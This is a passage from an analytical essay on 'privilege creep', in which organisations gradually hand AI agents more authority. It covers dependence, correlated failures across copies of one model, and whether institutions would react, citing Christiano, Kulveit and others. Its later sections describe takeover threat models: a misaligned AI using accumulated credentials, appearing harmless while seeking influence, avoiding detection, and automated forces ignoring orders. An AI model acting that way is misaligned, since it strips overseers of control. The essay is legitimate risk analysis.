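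An office could raise an agent's spending limit in the same way. It might let the agent spend $100 without asking, then double the limit after every three months without trouble. Each new limit is only twice an amount that has already proved safe, but after ten doublings the agent can spend $102,400. A manager asked to approve that limit on the first day would probably have refused.

The comparison is limited because the seals gained no authority. NASA's history shows how people come to accept a risk, but not how a system gains power. NASA also stopped flying whenever it found a defect that plainly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. The problems it normalised were ambiguous ones that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. An organisation might therefore react quickly to an agent that deletes a live database but still get used to one that regularly goes slightly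 beyond its instructions.

### Why people hand over control

Early discussions of AI risk often assumed that developers would confine a powerful system and that it would have to escape. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, pointed out that people might release it themselves because of competitive pressure, criminal aims, ethical beliefs, confidence that the system is safe, or desperation. In what he calls the gradual takeover, companies, governments and individuals hand AI systems one function after another because the systems do the work well and make money, until AI makes all the decisions. People know this is risky, but by then they have built too much around the systems to stop relying on them.

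Sotala also describes a system that officially only advises a company. Its advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. In his earlier posts he says that following a system's recommendations is a good way to avoid blame. Rest or a lighter workload would not remove this reason for rubber-stamping, because employees would still have to answer for rejecting good advice and could still blame the system if they accepted bad advice.

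Competition is central to the account that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions than people about investments and supplies, so that firms with strict human oversight fall behind. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a response that largely agrees, extends this to every level of society, arguing that those who cede more control to AI win at the expense of those who cede less.

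This holds only where delegation is profitable even after the cost of the system's mistakes. In 2012 a fault in Knight Capital's trading software cost the firm $440 million. Sotala thinks the risk of such losses will hold established companies back, but that startups, which have less to lose, will be tempted to take it and can then put pressure on everyone else. Competition can therefore favour oversight for a while, particularly where one error is very expensive and the firm that makes it has to pay, but much less where other people bear the loss.

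### How dependence makes withdrawal costly

Suppose an agent costs a firm $100,000 a year more in mistakes than it saves in wages. In its first month, returning the work to staff would cost $5,000, and the firm would do it at once. Three years later the agent is no better, but the staff have left and other systems rely on its output, so the change would cost $600,000 and take six years to pay for itself. A manager with an annual budget will probably keep the agent.

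Dependence can begin before the agent arrives. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace. If nobody trains as a claims assessor because the job seems doomed, insurers will soon need AI to assess claims, whether or not it does the job well. Mitchell and colleagues worry that beginners who learn a job with AI from the start may never acquire the skills they would need to check it or take over from it.

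Dependence on a system threatens human control only when the system also makes decisions that people would want to make differently. A city can hardly manage a week without electricity, but the power grid doesn't govern the city, because it doesn't decide who gets a loan or which building to bomb. A hospital that can't run without AI transcription has a reliability problem. If it also depends on an AI system to choose which patients to admit, it may have lost some control as well.

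### A thousand firms and one model

One objection to the argument is that scattered permissions don't combine into a single power. If 1,000 firms each let an AI system pay invoices, the result may be 1,000 small risks and nothing larger. Whether this objection holds depends partly on whether the systems are related.

Suppose 1,000 firms each use an AI system that has a 1% chance of paying a new kind of fraudulent invoice in a given month. If the systems fail independently, about ten firms will lose money that month, and almost never more than 25. If instead all the systems are copies of one model with identical instructions, and they receive the same invoice, then either all of them will pay it or none will. There is a 1% chance that every firm loses money and a 99% chance that none does.

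Real copies fall somewhere in between, because firms give them different instructions, records and payment limits, and a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. Suppose there is a 2% chance that criminals find an invoice that fools half of the copies. The average is still ten firms:

| AI systems in the 1,000 firms | Average number of firms fooled | Chance that 100 or more are fooled in the same month |
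|---|---:|---:|
| Unrelated | 10 | Practically zero |
| Copies of one model, different setups | 10 | 2% |
| Copies of one model, identical setups | 10 | 1% |

A regulator who looked only at the average loss would see no difference between these cases. The difference is in the spread around the average. For *n* firms that each have a probability *p* of failure, with a correlation of *ρ* between any two of them, it is:

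standard deviation = √(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*))

With 1,000 firms that each have a 1% chance of failure, the standard deviation of the number of failures is about 3 if the failures are independent and 99 if they are perfectly correlated. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises it from about 3 to 10. Two firms that compared their records would never notice a correlation that weak.

Copies of a model can fail together without communicating, sharing a goal or having any information about one another. They may share a flaw, an attacker may send them all the same message, or their developer may update them all on the same day. Buying models from different developers helps, but perhaps less than one would hope, since the models may have learned from much of the same text. People's habits can be correlated too. For example, Anthropic's customers and OpenAI's staff both wrote broad `python` rules.

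Similarity also has an advantage, because the developer can correct or switch off every copy at once. If the fraudulent invoices arrive over several weeks, the first victim's report can protect the other 999 firms, whereas unrelated systems might each need a separate repair. So copies of one model make a very large failure more likely but easier to stop. Which effect matters more depends on whether the damage spreads faster than the developer can respond.

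### Acting alike and acting together

Separate permissions held by many copies of an AI system become one power only if somebody or something uses them for a common purpose. If 1,000 copies each pay a fraudulent invoice, a criminal gets richer but the copies gain nothing. The permissions also have to be of a kind that adds up. Money from 1,000 firms can go into one account, but permission to read 1,000 calendars doesn't add up to permission to change any of them.

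The model's developer is the most obvious candidate for a common user of these permissions. A company that can change how every copy behaves has some influence over all 1,000 firms' payments, and so does anyone who takes control of its update system. Each firm thought it was giving one permission to one agent. Contracts, audits and the law limit how the developer can use this influence, but these safeguards have to work because the firms' separate decisions no longer keep control of the permissions divided.

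The copies could also pursue a common purpose if the model had goals of its own that persisted from one job to the next. They might not need to exchange messages, since identical systems could all respond to the same public event. But a common purpose requires many assumptions about the model that correlated mistakes do not, so evidence that copies make the same errors doesn't show that they share a plan.

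Unrelated systems can also become connected. Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agents: those that one organisation governs, those that several organisations run under agreed rules, and those that meet on the open internet with no central authority. A single organisation can control less of what happens in the second case than in the first, and less still in the third. Groups of agents may also acquire abilities that no individual agent has and that nobody approved. If the 1,000 firms' agents start to negotiate and trade with one another, it matters less that they came from different developers.

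In Kulveit and colleagues' account, AI systems can act alike without sharing a model or a plan because they respond to the same incentives. A thousand unrelated systems might each advise their firm to replace more staff and to lobby against a tax on automation, because each is meant to raise profits. People in the same jobs might have given the same advice, and companies lobbied for their own interests long before AI. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, though, firms would no longer need employees who could refuse, strike or quit.

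The premise therefore holds in a weaker form even for unrelated systems. Shared incentives can push many decisions in a direction that most people dislike. But they don't give any AI system control over all those decisions, so they are a much stronger reason to worry about badly directed institutions than about an AI takeover.

### Whether institutions would stop it

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and they expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species that acts for itself. Calling AI "normal" doesn't imply that its effects will be small, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

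Their argument depends on the difference between what a technology can do and how widely society has adopted it. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates their three stages with a language model. Building the model is invention, turning it into a tool for legal research is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Diffusion is slow because organisations have to change how they work and deal with regulation. If important institutions adopt AI over decades, people have time to notice and correct problems, and the premise that everything happens before they react is probably false.

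The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of this for jobs but not for AI's dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They concede that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its procedures. They propose resilience, which means spreading defences across society instead of relying on one chokepoint. After early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, the response was better testing, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws, without restrictions on who could use a computer. They also admit that the US government is bad at the ordinary policymaking that resilience requires.

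The slow spread of AI is less reassuring about privilege creep than about sudden job losses. Gradual adoption gives people time to react, but it also lets dependence grow in steps small enough to seem unremarkable. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* points out that Narayanan himself seems to expect AI to take over most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Tim Cook. That would be an enormous transfer of authority, however long it took.

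Much then depends on whether people whose work is "AI control" really control anything. If they resemble Anthropic's testers, most of whom approved a planted dangerous command, Narayanan and Kapoor's future could look to the people living in it much like the one Kulveit and colleagues fear. The two futures could be quite different if organisations provide time to check, independent tests and narrow permissions. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields but disputes their conclusion, largely because of what superintelligent systems might do. Neither side can settle what such systems might do by pointing to how organisations adopted electricity.

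Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, makes a different objection, that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their account, society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition", whereas people have historically organised against technologies, fought over them and sometimes reversed course. He expects the mere anticipation of very powerful AI to provoke major social conflict, possibly before such AI exists.

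Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that companies profiting from AI will use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, so the institutions people would use to resist will come under the same pressure. Resistance might fail for this reason, but they don't show that it would. Jedlička shows that other futures are possible, but not that the opposition would win or that its victory would leave people with more control. For example, a movement against AI in one country might only move the work to another.

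### Whether incidents would prompt tightening

Organisations often take authority back after something goes wrong, as AWS did after the outage involving Kiro. How much this helps depends on how often it happens. Suppose an organisation's agents gain 10% more permissions each year, and the organisation withdraws 20% of all their permissions after every serious incident. If an incident happens every two years, total permissions shrink by about 3% over each two-year cycle, but if one happens every three years, they grow by about 6% over each three-year cycle.

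Fewer incidents can thus lead to more authority, which is reasonable if the systems have become safer. In *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) worries about cases in which they haven't. He argues that people may not respond strongly until they have had a clear warning. If they are good at fixing small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one, and the first large failure could come when they depend on AI too heavily to recover. This would be hard to disprove in advance, since a long period with few incidents is consistent with both his view and the systems being safe. Planted errors and rehearsed failures could provide some of the missing warnings.

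Tighter controls can also weaken over time. After Challenger, NASA changed its launch rules, brought astronauts into management and began to record every anomaly. But its new safety office never got the direct authority that investigators had recommended, later budget cuts reduced the safety staff again, and each safe return strengthened the belief that shuttle flights were routine. In 2003, 17 years after Challenger, foam from the fuel tank struck the shuttle Columbia's wing, and a second crew of seven died. Engineers had grown used to the foam much as they had to the damaged seals. Vaughan cautions that hindsight draws attention to the reforms that failed and away from any accidents that other reforms prevented.

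### Accidents

Whether small grants lead to disaster also depends on the kind of disaster. An accident requires only a mistake, or an attacker, and enough access to do serious damage. A well-meaning agent with broad permissions can delete a database, so accidents are an exception to some critics' claim that authority is dangerous only if an AI system or the person controlling it would misuse it.

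Accidents become a loss of control only if recovery also fails. Christiano describes how this might happen through a "correlated automation failure" during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems behave badly in conditions unlike those in their training. This changes the conditions for other systems, which then fail too. Such a failure requires automation in many connected sectors and too few people or spare systems to take over. Neglected permissions could make it worse, but governments and companies would also have had to automate those sectors, often through explicit decisions like the one that made Maven permanent.

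### A better starting position for a misaligned system

A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers and users didn't intend. In the usual takeover story, such a system has to escape confinement and gather resources while people try to stop it. A system that already holds working credentials for banks, code and email can skip much of that. Sotala (2016) notes in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that an AI which had slowly acquired power could later find a way to make itself far more powerful.

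Privilege creep gives an AI system access, but to take control from humans the system would also need misaligned goals that last beyond a single task, the ability to plan, and some way to avoid detection until it acted. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, and he expects people to act to reduce the risk. Christiano considers influence-seeking very plausible but says he doesn't know how often training would produce it. He notes that a system that wanted influence would at first try to be useful and look harmless, so a record of good behavior is only weak evidence that a system doesn't seek influence.

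The surplus access may never matter in this way if the systems are not misaligned. But a dishonest employee at the developer or a thief with a stolen credential could exploit the same access, and either would need much less than an AI system with secret long-term plans.

### Authority that people can't take back

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, Christiano named two obstacles to reversing large-scale delegation: people might have no alternative to the AI systems, and the systems might be able to stop them. Without an alternative, withdrawal is harmful, perhaps ruinous, but a determined enough government could still go through with it, whereas determination isn't enough if the systems can resist.

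Resistance would require AI systems that act against orders and have the means to succeed. In one of Christiano's examples, military leaders find that their largely automated forces ignore an order. The leaders still have formal authority, but it has no effect, and an attempt to restore control may depend on the same forces. A commenter on his post stresses that such gradual scenarios still involve military force, since AI systems would eventually control the weapons that matter. Forgotten permissions in office software don't lead to this outcome by themselves, because somebody has to build automated forces and put them under systems that people can't override.

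Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose authority without any fighting, because economies and governments serve people partly out of need. Wages make up around 60% of US output and consumer spending around 70%, and states rely on their citizens' taxes and work. If AI did nearly all the work, a state could fund itself with taxes from AI companies and would have less reason to listen to its citizens. People might remain wealthy while losing influence, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, or they might struggle to afford food and energy. Either outcome requires far more than a failure to tidy up permissions. AI would have to outcompete people at almost everything, and society would have to fail to share the gains in a way that preserves people's influence.

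Short of those extremes, an organisation can test how hard it would be to take authority back by switching off an agent for a week each year and recording which work stops. But 1,000 firms that each passed this test might still fail if they all ran it at the same time and planned to hire the same 200 temporary bookkeepers.
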